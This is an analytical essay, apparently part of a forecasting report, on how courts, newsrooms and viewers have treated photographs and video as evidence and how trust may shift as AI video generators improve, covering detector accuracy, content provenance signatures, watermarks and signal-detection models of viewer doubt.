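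This rule also made even undetectable fakes less likely to reach a jury, because a forger needed a witness who would lie under oath and face cross-examination. But judges never fully accepted that photographs were only sketches. In 1882 Georgia's chief justice, James Jackson, approved the use of a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat because it "would be more accurate than the memory of witnesses", as quoted in Cabinet.

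### Recordings that no witness can confirm

If a burglar sets off a hidden camera in an empty shop, nobody can swear from memory that the picture is accurate, so Wigmore's theory would seem to keep it out of evidence. *Evidence-Admissibility and Weight of Photographs* (Collier, 1964) describes how California judges solved this problem. In *People v. Doggett* (1948), prosecutors had no eyewitness, but they had photographs of a married couple committing what was then a sexual offence, apparently taken by the couple in their own apartment. The couple's landlord identified the photographs, an expert testified that they were not composites or fakes, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

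California's highest court endorsed this approach in *People v. Bowley* (1963), quoting a lawyer's description of photographs as "silent witnesses who speak for themselves". It still overturned the conviction, because the only witness had taken part in the alleged offence and state law required independent support for an accomplice's testimony. Prosecutors had a film, but she was the person who vouched for its accuracy, so the court concluded that it could not support the testimony it depended on. The same problem arises whenever a litigant supplies both a clip and the only evidence that the clip is genuine.

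Other courts followed. The judges in *Ferguson v. Com* adopted the silent witness theory, quoting a revised edition of Wigmore's treatise. Under that passage, a photograph could be good evidence even if no human had seen the event, provided that a party showed that the process that produced it was accurate. According to Understanding Evidence's *Key Points* (2018), lawyers use the theory for X-rays, surveillance tapes and pictures from cash machines. Courts could still demand more than a familiar scene, however, and in 1999 a New York court excluded a shop's surveillance tape.

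Collier noticed a gap in the reasoning in *Doggett*. The expert said only that the photographs were not faked, which doesn't by itself establish that the events took place. The judges relied on the common knowledge that a camera records actual events. They reasoned that an unaltered photograph from a camera must show a scene that was in front of the lens.

AI generators make that last step unreliable because a synthetic clip may not come from a camera and may have no seam where somebody joined two pictures. An expert who finds no sign of editing has therefore ruled out much less than the expert in 1948 did. This makes the silent witness theory, which lets courts accept recordings that no eyewitness can confirm, the part of photographic law most exposed to AI. Courts have used the theory for about 80 years, roughly half as long as they have accepted photographs.

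### The digital scare

In 1982 *National Geographic* used a computer to move two pyramids at Giza closer together to fit its cover. Three years later *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored picture of a flying saucer on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". In 1990 Adobe released Photoshop, which brought this kind of editing to ordinary computers. In June 1994 *Time* darkened the police photograph of O. J. Simpson, who was accused of murder, for its cover. *Newsweek* printed the same photograph unaltered, so anybody at a news-stand could see the change.

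Some theorists declared photography dead. Carter describes American legal scholars who argued, in articles such as "A Picture is Worth a Thousand Lies" (1992), that courts should exclude every digital photograph unless its owner had incontrovertible proof that it was accurate. In 2000 the philosopher Barbara Savedoff predicted that faith in photographs would weaken "inevitably, if slowly and painfully" if people altered them as often as not.

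Lawmakers largely ignored the proposals. A British House of Lords committee studied digital images in 1998 and advised against special requirements for authenticating them. It recommended that judges learn more about the subject and that police keep secure records of how they handled image files. Courts in the United States and Canada also kept their old rules, and by 2010 Carter had found no significant decision on a challenge to photographs because they were digital.

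An article from The Florida Bar gives the usual defence of this inaction, which is that software could not alter a photograph without a person's help, and a witness still had to swear in court that the picture was accurate and face cross-examination. This defence works for a photograph with an eyewitness, but it works poorly for security footage, where the witness can describe only the camera system and not the event.

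Newsrooms punished photographers who manipulated images, and Habgood-Coote credits this with keeping documentary photographs trusted. In 2003, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* fired the photographer Brian Walski for merging two pictures from the war in Iraq.

Trust in photographs lasted even though people were not good at spotting fakes. *Can People Identify Original and Manipulated Photos of Real-World Scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), published 27 years after Photoshop appeared, found that participants had only a limited ability to tell altered photographs from originals. Those who correctly picked an altered one often could not find the alteration. Near-chance results in video tests are therefore a poor reason on their own to expect trust in video to collapse, because people went on using photographs under similar conditions.

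It is hard to say whether people trusted photographs as much after they became easy to fake. The argument that trust survived relies mainly on the behavior of courts and editors, who could have kept using photographs while trusting them somewhat less. Detecting a slow decline would take a survey that repeated the same question about news photographs from the 1980s onward. Regina Rini, who is more worried about deepfakes than most philosophers, thinks that Photoshop had already eroded the authority of still photographs by 2020 and that few people noticed because they could check a doubtful photograph against video.

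### Rini and Habgood-Coote

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. They expose false statements, as when a White House tape showed in 1974 that Richard Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. They also deter false statements, the effect Diamantis and colleagues summarise. Rini considers deterrence more important because it applies even when nobody has filmed anything.

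The argument depends on a contrast between photographs and paintings. Someone who learns about a place from a painting has to trust the painter's skill and honesty, as she would with a verbal description. Learning about it from a photograph is closer to seeing it. If viewers begin to suspect fakes, they have to trust the person who supplied the recording, so the recording becomes testimony and can no longer serve as an independent check on what people say.

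Rini expects this to happen through a series of public disputes, or "backstop crises", in which a recording seems to settle a question until somebody plausibly calls it a deepfake. These disputes damage trust because even viewers who reach the right answer will wonder whether the next recording is real. Rini wrote this in 2020, looking perhaps five or ten years ahead.

Habgood-Coote rejects the contrast between seeing for oneself and trusting somebody. People who read a thermometer rely on those who designed, made and maintained it, even if they never think about them. People who learn from photographs likewise rely on a practice of taking, editing and publishing them. Deepfakes make that practice less reliable, but it always involved some cheating, so the change is one of degree.

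People were faking photographs and films long before deepfakes. In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors and Paris streets, replaced the actors' heads with those of the city's defeated revolutionaries, and sold the results as pictures of their crimes. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". The *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s. Habgood-Coote argues that if deepfakes destroy all knowledge from video, these earlier fakes would already have destroyed all knowledge from photographs.

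The historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote draws on, argues that reform came from within journalism. In the 1880s reporters used "faking" as a neutral word for adding colourful details to a story. By the late 1890s they had begun to define themselves by their commitment to facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures, and faked news photographs became less common after the 1930s.

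*Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) also challenges both Rini and Fallis, and argues that deepfake technology is not particularly well suited to making believable political misinformation.

Court history supports Habgood-Coote's view. For most of the time that judges have admitted photographs, someone had to vouch for each one, so a photograph in court was already partly testimony. Even Rini's best example, the Watergate tape, depends on people and institutions. It was convincing partly because it came from Nixon's own recording system and he gave it up only after a long legal struggle. Even today, a claim that such a tape was made with AI would be weak.

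The newspaper history is less reassuring than Habgood-Coote suggests. Editors could reform their newspapers because they controlled what was printed and could dismiss photographers who cheated. Nobody has that power over strangers online or the litigants that Diamantis and colleagues worry about. The reform also took decades, and nobody measured what newspaper readers believed in the meantime. As late as the 1930s, a historian took Appert's composites for genuine photographs of staged scenes.

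Habgood-Coote also relied on the limits of the technology at the time. The paper describes most deepfakes as crude and stresses the large image collections, skill and computing power needed to make a good one. That account fits the fake Volodymyr Zelensky video of 2022 but no longer holds for the recent generators tested in *DF26*, some of which need only a written description.

Six years later, Rini's forecast has come partly true. Many viewers have doubted genuine clips, such as the one of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop, and the disputes often look like the crises that Rini described. But federal judges rarely see recordings challenged as deepfakes. The most important part of the forecast, that people will become more careless with the truth as they trust recordings less, has not been tested. Rini suspects that people have lied less about public events since recording became widespread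 but gives no measurements. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether lying had increased again.

### What is different about video now

Appert's pictures required actors, a camera, separate photographs of the streets and a lot of painting. Photoshop removed the need for a darkroom but still required some skill and a photograph to work on. Video was even harder to fake. Rini told New Philosopher that until five or ten years earlier, only Hollywood studios could produce convincing fakes of the kind that people could now make free on their phones. Current generators also remove the need for source footage, so an ordinary person can now fake video of an event that was never filmed.

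The pace of the technical change is less unusual. Eight years separated *National Geographic*'s pyramids from Photoshop, and about eight years separated the first face-swapping tools on Reddit from generators that could make whole scenes with sound. But forgers can now respond to doubts faster than before. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured the incident, but journalists then found two recordings from different angles. Rini points out that the second recording was strong evidence because nobody could have faked it so quickly.

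In the mayor example, when fakes are easy to make, a clip of the slap raises a viewer's belief that it happened from 10% to about 53%. A second clip from another angle should raise it to about 92% if it is independent and just as informative. But if a forger who could make the first clip could just as easily make the second, belief should stay near 53%. Asking for more footage used to be a good way to test a suspicious recording. It now works only when the new footage comes from a source the forger could not control.

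During the Photoshop years, people who doubted a photograph could look for video. When an odd picture of Joe Biden apparently sucking his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist checked the video of the event. No equally vivid medium exists for checking a video, so viewers who doubt a clip must turn to witnesses, records and the history of the file. Rini adds that moving pictures with sound feel more like real life than still ones do, so losing confidence in them may be more unsettling. Nobody has tested whether it is more unsettling by comparing the two losses directly.

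### How long adjustment took

The table gives rough dates for the main adjustments. Each starting date marks the first important case or the period when a practice was common, and choosing a different one would change the measured length of the adjustment. For example, the first adjustment took 42 years if counted from the publication of Daguerre's process in 1839.

| Adjustment | Start | End | Years |
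|---|---|---|---|
| American judges settle on requiring a witness for photographs | 1859 | 1881 | 22 |
| "Fake" becomes an insult among American journalists | 1880s | Late 1890s | 10 to 20 |
| Faked news photographs become less common | 1880s | 1930s | About 50 |
| California judges accept photographs that no eyewitness can confirm | 1948 | 1963 | 15 |
| Judges adopt special rules for digital photographs | 1990 | None by 2010 | More than 20 |

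A reasonable estimate is that courts will take 15 to 25 years to settle how to treat a new kind of recording, and they often end up doing nothing. The range for news organisations is wider, about 10 to 50 years, because journalists condemned faking long before they mostly stopped doing it.

Both ranges could be too long for video, because editors already belong to a profession with rules against manipulation. If the federal committee's draft deepfake rule took effect in December 2029, that would be 12 years after the first face-swapping tools, which would be quick by the standards in the table. The ranges could also be too short, because the people who film most disputed events today belong to no profession that could discipline them.

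Forecasters also think of photography as a precedent partly because it kept its authority. Spirit photographs lost their authority as evidence of ghosts, but few people would now count that as a failure of trust in photography. One medium stayed trusted through two scares, which shows that this is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is. The dates in the table come from judges and journalists, who leave records of their decisions. Ordinary viewers may have changed their minds much faster, or hardly at all.

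## Whether detection software and proof of origin can replace the viewer's judgement

A viewer who cannot tell by looking whether a clip is genuine can run software that searches the file for traces of AI, or check a record of the file's origin, but neither can yet replace the viewer's judgement. Detectors often fail on video from generators missing from their training data, and most genuine footage carries no record that a stranger can check.

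### How well detectors do on new generators

A detector is a neural network that learns from a large set of clips marked real or fake, then scores how fake each new clip seems. Early detectors relied on flaws typical of face swaps, such as flicker between frames or the edge where the new face met the old picture. Newer generators make the whole picture at once, so they leave no such edge. *Generative Deepfake Videos in the Foundation-Model Era* (Raza, Ho and colleagues, 2026) traces how these flaws have disappeared with each generation of the technology.

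Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, which is the chance, in percent, that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100, and guessing gives 50.

*DF26* reports AUROC for nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. They scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on the older kinds of fake in CelebDF++, but between 44.0 and 69.7 on the fully generated DF26 clips. The detector that had done best on the older fakes fell to 49.8, which is about chance. One detector scored 13.6 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated those fakes as more genuine than real footage. Reversing its scores would have worked well on those clips, but only for someone who already knew which generator had made them.

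The student volunteers in the same study did about as well as GenD-PE, the best of these detectors. Their hit and false alarm rates on the DF26 clips correspond to an AUROC of about 71, assuming the usual normal distributions, compared with 69.7 for GenD-PE.

Much of the failure came from old training data. In a further test, the researchers retrained GenD-PE on only about 71 fakes from one open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The table shows its AUROC before and after retraining, alongside the share of fakes that volunteers caught.

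| Generator | Fakes volunteers caught | GenD-PE before | GenD-PE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5 | 96.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6 | 95.6 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3 | 93.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| LTX 2.3, from still pictures | 25.2% | 86.5 | 67.0 |

Retraining made the detector very good at spotting videos from three commercial generators it had not been trained on, but it did not help with Kling and made LTX videos harder to detect. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 barely changed the average across all generators, and retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it. A developer with far more data could probably do better, but would still have to repeat the work for each important new model.

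The LTX row is the most encouraging in the table for combining people and software. Volunteers could not tell those clips from real footage at all, yet several detectors scored around 80 or higher on them before any retraining, so the software must be using traces that people can't see.

Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the federal evidence committee that she doubted any such method would ever be reliable, and she could still turn out to be right. A detector can only use differences between synthetic and real video, so if a generator's clips matched camera footage in every measurable respect, the best possible AUROC would be 50. The retrained GenD-PE's scores above 93 suggest that some leading generators still leave detectable differences. But those scores come from clips that nobody had tried to disguise, whereas a forger can run a public detector on fifty versions of a fake and release the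 one that looks most genuine.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

When GenD-PE's threshold is set so that it mislabels real and fake clips at the same rate, that rate is about 36% on DF26. A verdict of "real" is therefore about 1.8 times as likely for a real clip as for a fake. In the mayor's case, a viewer who has only heard of the clip should be 36% sure the slap happened, and that verdict should raise her belief to about 50%. Watching the clip herself and finding it convincing would raise it to 47%. Both together could raise it to about 61% if her mistakes were independent of the software's.

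A platform has a harder job than she does, because it has to judge everything. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 clips are fake and the platform is willing to flag 1% of real ones by mistake, or nine or ten clips. On Veo 3.1, the retrained GenD-PE would catch about 27 of the 50 fakes. A detector with the score of 69.7 would catch about three, so most of the clips it flagged would be genuine. (Both figures again assume bell curves.)

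Meta has accepted that it will make such mistakes. In September 2026 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called its rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked it to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are consistently and fundamentally inadequate*). Eleven weeks later, Meta said it would limit recommendations of realistic AI images, video and audio that nobody had disclosed as AI. Creators can appeal when the company wrongly detects AI (Puri, 2026, *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). An appeal helps a creator who can wait days, but does much less for a bystander whose clip matters only on the evening she posts it.

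Many people now just ask a chatbot whether a video is real. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), the news-rating company NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos of false claims, removed the visible watermark with a free tool, and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had made it. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fake clip of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old.

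The test dates from January 2026, so newer models may do better. It included no real clips, so it can't show how often the chatbots mistake real video for fake. But the chatbots rarely said that they couldn't do the task. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, although an OpenAI spokesman confirmed that it had no such ability. This matters to someone deciding whether to share a video, because a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer.

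Courts can hire forensic experts, who examine a file's structure and history as well as the picture, but Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that there are too few of them to check suspected fakes. Prosecutors who charge someone with making a deepfake must prove that the media is AI-generated. A jury acquitted the defendant in New Hampshire's first such prosecution, and Sandle's *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (2026) treats the verdict as a sign of how hard that proof has become. Juries acquit for many reasons, so one verdict is weak evidence for that claim.

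### Signatures, watermarks and custody logs

Proof of origin avoids the guessing by recording facts when somebody makes the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. Its records go by the name Content Credentials, and they work roughly like this:

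1. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the recording changes.
2. It signs the hash, together with details such as the time and the type of device, using a secret key.
3. Anyone can later recompute the hash and use a matching public key to check the signature.
4. A program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry when somebody edits the file, so the history grows with each change.

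A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the scene was real, because somebody could point a signing camera at a good screen playing a synthetic video, or use it to film actors. The signing itself can also fail, as it did in 2025, when Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

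Watermarks identify synthetic media rather than genuine footage. Google's SynthID, for example, is an invisible pattern designed to survive cropping. In NewsGuard's test, Gemini correctly identified all five pictures from Google's own generator after their visible marks were removed. But Google offered the check only for content from its own tools, so a clip without a SynthID mark could still come from another company's generator.

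Finding a watermark is close to proof that AI made or altered the clip. A missing watermark is weaker evidence that the clip is genuine, but still useful. Suppose that 60% of fakes carry a mark that survives and no genuine clips do. A genuine clip is then 2.5 times as likely as a fake to have no mark. A forger with something to gain will avoid marked generators or strip the mark, which brings that ratio back towards 1. Brookings likewise expected early on that watermarks would help with content from popular models but be of limited use when the stakes are high. LTX 2.3, the generator whose clips fooled DF26's volunteers most often, is an open model that people can run on their own machines, where no company can make them keep a mark.

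Police departments usually rely on custody logs to authenticate body-camera footage. They upload each recording to a storage system, which computes a hash and records who opens, copies or edits the file. A Washington Post reporter used Sora 2 to make fake body-camera footage (CU Boulder, 2025). Such a fake would fool some people online, but a defence lawyer who asked the department for the matching log entry would find none. However, the department keeps the log, so if the police are accused of altering the footage, the log is convincing only to someone who trusts the people and the supplier who run it.

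### One clip from phone to courtroom

Suppose a bystander films the mayor's slap on a phone that signs its videos, then cuts out the first ten seconds. If her editing app supports Content Credentials, it adds an entry for the cut and the record remains valid. If it does not, the hash no longer matches and the signature fails, even though the cut was innocent.

She then sends the clip to a friend. The messaging app compresses the video to save data, which changes almost every pixel, and typically discards the attached record. The friend posts this copy on a social network, which compresses it again. The feed then has no proof of origin to show viewers, although the original clip had it. A television station that downloads the copy can sign its own broadcast, but that signature proves only that the station published the clip.

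If the bystander still has the original file from her phone, a lawyer can check its signature and compare it with the copy that circulated online. If she deleted it, the lawyer has to rely on her testimony, the background details and whatever a forensic expert can find. Signatures are therefore much more useful in court cases than on social media, where viewers can't ask for the original.

### Who signs, and what the law requires

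Signing began with expensive equipment. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony announced a professional camcorder that signs video in 2025. Google's Pixel 10 phones, from the same year, sign every photograph taken with their camera app, but photographs are easier to sign than video. Published figures on how much of the video in circulation carries a valid signature, or how often viewers open one, are hard to find. Probably only a very small share of bystander video in 2026 is signed.

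Companies that make video generators have their own reasons to attach records of origin. Before Sora's release, OpenAI planned to attach them to its videos, as ABA Journal's *Is the legal system ready for AI-generated deepfake videos?* noted in 2024. It also put a visible logo on the videos, which made the chatbots in NewsGuard's test far more accurate. Even so, Grok mistook the logo on one fake for a broadcaster's and described the clip as a report from "Sora News", which does not exist. A person who had never heard of Sora could easily make the same mistake.

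Laws are also starting to require proof of origin. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic media, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market. Under the timetable California adopted in 2025, its AI Transparency Act has required large generator companies to embed hidden marks and offer a free checking tool since the same day. From 1 January 2027, it requires large platforms to show users any record of origin they find, and from 2028 it requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing.

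These laws will mostly affect people who weren't trying to deceive anybody. Mike Masnick makes this complaint about the European rules in a Techdirt article criticizing Anthropic's decision to watermark text, and it applies to video too. A small film studio will keep the mark, but somebody forging evidence for a custody fight will not. The marks could still identify many of the synthetic clips in an ordinary feed, which are mostly entertainment or advertising. The California platform rule matters more for real footage, because a platform that has to display records of a video's origin has a reason to stop deleting them.

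### Honest footage without a signature

If signing became common, genuine clips without a signature would look suspect. A missing signature means almost nothing if only 2% of genuine clips are signed. If 90% are signed, and no fakes are, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by ten. In the mayor's case, the viewer who was 36% sure after hearing that a clip existed should fall to about 5% on learning that it is unsigned, below the 10% she started with.

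That calculation is correct on average, but it puts bystanders with old phones at a serious disadvantage. People whose videos lack signatures will tend to be poorer, or to live where signing phones are rare. Some will have removed the record on purpose, because a file showing when, where and on what device they filmed soldiers could put them in danger. Much of the footage that matters most to human rights groups comes from these people.

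For now the feed gives them some protection, because so many copies lose their records that a missing one means little. For courts, however, the warning signs Capra proposed for draft Rule 901(c) already include missing metadata. Starling Lab points out that even without a new rule, judges could adopt a stricter minority reading of the existing one and refuse to accept a witness's word alone. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that after New York's high court excluded the untraceable abuse videos, defence lawyers called the ruling a "clarion call" for verification.

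Jurors may also need instruction on what a missing signature means. Maura Grossman, who helped draft one of the earlier proposals for a deepfake rule, worries that if courts overdo their warnings, jurors "will become cynical and question all evidence, even legitimate evidence", Thomson Reuters reported. She doesn't want them inspecting clips too closely either. A sensible instruction would say that a valid signature counts strongly in favour of a recording, and that its absence counts against one only if the person who made the recording could be expected to have provided a signature.

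## Estimated paths for public and judicial trust

Signed video will probably stay rare for some years, so trust in recordings depends mainly on how viewers and judges respond to better fakes. Trust will most likely change gradually. In viewing tests, people now reject roughly a third of real clips, and by 2031 they will probably reject about 40%. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that this share will rise much faster. Federal evidence rules will probably change later than viewers' attitudes, and there is about a one-in-four chance that a deepfake rule will be in force by the end of 2031.

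### How earlier forecasts fared

In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at the University of Michigan, warned in 2018 that society was "careening toward an infopocalypse", a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas. Ovadya had been one of the few people to raise the alarm about misinformation on social media in mid-2016. *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) describes a projection for the next two decades that included "reality apathy", in which people give up trying to work out what is true.

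That forecast runs to 2038 and has no measurable outcome, so nobody can score it yet. Ovadya was right that tools for faking reality would become easy to use. The evidence for apathy is weaker, since the German newspaper readers who learned how hard fakes are to spot then read more news.

Others expected the damage sooner. BuzzFeed's *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020) appeared six months before a US presidential election, but no deepfake is known to have decided it. GZERO Media's *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat* raised the same fear before the 2024 vote, though it noted that the limited quality and availability of video generators were still the main barrier.

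The sceptics' forecasts were more accurate. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI. Simon and Altay were assessing their own forecast, but no strong evidence contradicts their finding.

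Their success is only a rough guide to trust in video. They predicted that fakes would not change many votes, which could be true even if viewers came to doubt more real footage. The 2024 elections also don't show what happens once the barrier that GZERO Media described is gone, because they came before generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2.

The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026 came from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol wrote that experts thought the share might be "as much as 90 percent" (quoted by Harrison in *Experts*). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) misstates the prediction as 92% and gives the actual share as about 52%, a figure from the search-marketing company Graphite. Because 90% was an upper limit, 52% doesn't strictly contradict it. Neither number measures the share of video that is fake, because "content" includes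 text and most synthetic material isn't deceptive.

Forecasting sites ask more precise questions. On Metaculus, where volunteers enter probabilities, 81 people answered *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, a question about whether such a video about a 2018 candidate would get more than two million views. They gave it a 20% chance, and it did not happen. On *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), 187 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election defeat on a deepfake before 2025, and none did. Both groups thought the event was unlikely, but two questions are too few to show that the forecasters are well calibrated.

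On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price in *Generative AI video used as false evidence in criminal trial* implied a 75% chance of a publicly known case by the end of 2026, though very few people had traded in that market. The fabricated recording behind the Texas indictment would come close to qualifying if somebody showed that AI had made it.

The Manifold prediction market *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* stood at 68% in March 2026. Its resolution depends on whether its creator knows of any method that misclassifies fewer than 15% of fakes and fewer than 15% of real clips. A detector would need an AUROC of about 93 to do that, assuming its scores for real and fake clips are normally distributed with equal variance. The retrained detector in *DF26* did about that well or better on three commercial generators and fell short on the other four models.

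Public forecasting sites do not seem to have an open question on whether people or courts still trust real recordings. Forecasters have mostly asked about the effects of fakes, so estimates of doubt about genuine footage have to rely on other evidence.

### Four quantities to forecast

A useful forecast needs quantities that somebody could measure again in the same way.

The first is the false alarm rate in a standard test, meaning the share of real clips that people call fake. Members of the public would watch silent clips, half of them made by current generators, and call each one real or fake. Researchers would reuse the same real clips each time they ran the test. Nobody runs such a test yet, so the starting value has to come from recent one-off tests, which had false alarm rates of 24.0% (*DF26*), 36% (Sarfraz and colleagues), 36.5% (Xue and colleagues) and 42.0% (Runway).

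*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) provides a fifth estimate. In 5,436 judgments of genuine crisis videos, its reviewers called the video generated 22.8% of the time and answered "uncertain" 5.3% of the time. Splitting the uncertain answers evenly raises the share judged generated to about 25.5%. The average of the five estimates is 33%.

The second quantity is the share of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey who worry about what is real and fake in online news, which was 58% in 2025. The question is broader than video, but it has a baseline and a large sample, and it is likely to continue.

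The third is the share of federal judges who see a party challenge a recording as a deepfake over a two-year period. It was 1.6% for 2024 and 2025.

The fourth is the date when Rule 901(c), the federal committee's draft deepfake rule, or an equivalent takes effect. An equivalent is any federal rule that requires the side offering a suspected fake to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. Florida State researchers Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose one in an article that Legal Theory Blog summarises. Under their version, the opponent would only have to identify a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the evidence. That is probably easier than the first step in the committee's draft, so honest proponents would face more hearings.

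### Extending the speech trend

The only repeated measurement of false alarms is Müller and Choong's listening game, in which players called 27.3% of real speech fake in 2021 and 35.9% in 2026. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, it is safer to extend the trend in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of real speech called fake.

- In 2021 the log-odds were ln(0.273 ÷ 0.727) = −0.98.
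- In 2026 they were ln(0.359 ÷ 0.641) = −0.58.
- The rise is 0.40 over five years, or 0.08 a year.
- Another five years at that rate gives −0.18 in 2031, which converts back to about 46%.

On the same line, players would reject 55% of the real speech they hear in 2036. Müller and Choong describe the gap between their studies as four years instead of five, which would make the 2031 figure 48%.

The arithmetic is correct, but two measurements can't show whether the trend is linear. The 2026 players also probably heard more fakes than real clips and learned the answer after each one, so some of the rise may be a sensible response to the game rather than growing distrust. If only half of the rise reflects growing distrust, the 2031 figure is 41%.

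Video is even harder to forecast. Results from recent tests range from 24% to 42%, a gap of 0.83 in log-odds, which equals about ten years of change at the rate of the speech trend. Starting from 33%, video would reach 42% in 2031 at that rate, but the video tests don't confirm that the speech trend applies.

### Why doubt could rise abruptly

Doubt may also rise more suddenly than a straight line implies. According to signal detection theory, a viewer who can hardly tell real video from fake has to rely on her beliefs about how common fakes are.

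Suppose that each clip gives a viewer an impression of fakeness, x. For real clips x follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and for fakes an identical curve centred on +d′/2. An impression of x makes the odds that the clip is fake e^(d′x) times higher. A viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "fake" once this evidence outweighs her prior belief, which happens when x is greater than

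c = ln(P(real) ÷ P(fake)) ÷ d′

Here P(real) and P(fake) are the shares of real and fake clips she expects. Her false alarm rate is the area under the real clips' curve above the threshold. Because the formula divides by d′, the same change in belief moves the threshold three times as far when d′ is 0.4 as when it is 1.2.

The table gives this ideal viewer's false alarm rate at three levels of sensitivity. The middle level is the average that Xue and colleagues measured.

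| Share of clips she believes are fake | d′ = 1.2 | d′ = 0.66 | d′ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% | 42% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 79% |
| 70% | 54% | 83% | 97% |

A viewer with a d′ of 1.2 becomes steadily more suspicious as her belief that a clip is fake rises from 30% to 70%. Over the same range, a viewer with a d′ of 0.4 goes from accepting almost every real clip to rejecting almost every one, and most of the change happens between 40% and 60%. Better generators lower d′, which makes the curve steeper, and give people a reason to think fakes are common, which moves them along the curve toward rejection.

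People's beliefs about how common fake video is affect how much real footage they reject, even when those beliefs are wrong. Someone who hears that half of the internet is AI-generated, and takes this to mean half of all video, is at the steepest part of the curve. If she then reads that the figure has reached 60%, she would be expected to reject nearly twice as much real footage at a d′ of 0.4, even if nobody has posted another fake.

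### Why real viewers would change more slowly

The ideal viewer judges every clip by its appearance and one overall belief, but real viewers also consider its source. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* used where a video came from and what they already knew about the person and the setting.

Suppose someone believes 70% of clips are fake but thinks a particular broadcaster is ten times as likely to show any given real clip as any given fake one. Her odds that a clip from the broadcaster is real are (3 ÷ 7) × 10, or about 4.3, which is a probability of 81%. At a d′ of 0.4, she should accept almost every clip the broadcaster shows and reject 97% of real clips from strangers. An abrupt loss of trust would then affect bystander footage much more than television news.

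Viewers also seem slow to notice how many fakes they are watching. In the test of crisis videos, about 90% of the 17,850 clips were generated. An ideal viewer who knew this proportion and had the reviewers' ability to tell real from fake (d′ of about 1.0) would have called 95% of the real videos fake, but the reviewers called 22.8% of them fake.

The formula can also run backwards, from a group's answers to the share of fakes it seems to have assumed.

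| Test | True share of fakes | Share that the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| *DF26*, new generators | 50% | 44% |
| Crisis videos | 90% | 44% |
| Xue and colleagues | 50% | 50% |
| Speech game, 2026 | About 65% | 52% |

The implied share barely depends on the true share. The *DF26* volunteers' answers settled near the true number of real clips, but the volunteers may have assumed an even split, as people often do when a test offers two answers. Players of the speech game moved only slightly above 50% despite constant feedback. Judging from these four tests, beliefs would have to change much more than they have so far before doubt rose abruptly.

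This is more reassuring about tests than about ordinary viewing. If volunteers expect half the clips in any test to be fake, their false alarm rate could stay near 40% even as they became far more dismissive of the clips in their feeds.

Differences between people smooth the curve too. Suppose viewers disagree about how common fakes are, so that when the typical estimate is 50%, two-thirds of viewers give estimates between 27% and 73%. As the typical estimate rises from 30% to 70%, the average false alarm rate at a d′ of 0.4 then rises from 19% to 76%, instead of from 1% to 97% if everyone agreed. The change is still large, but it would look like a steep rise over several years rather than a sudden jump.

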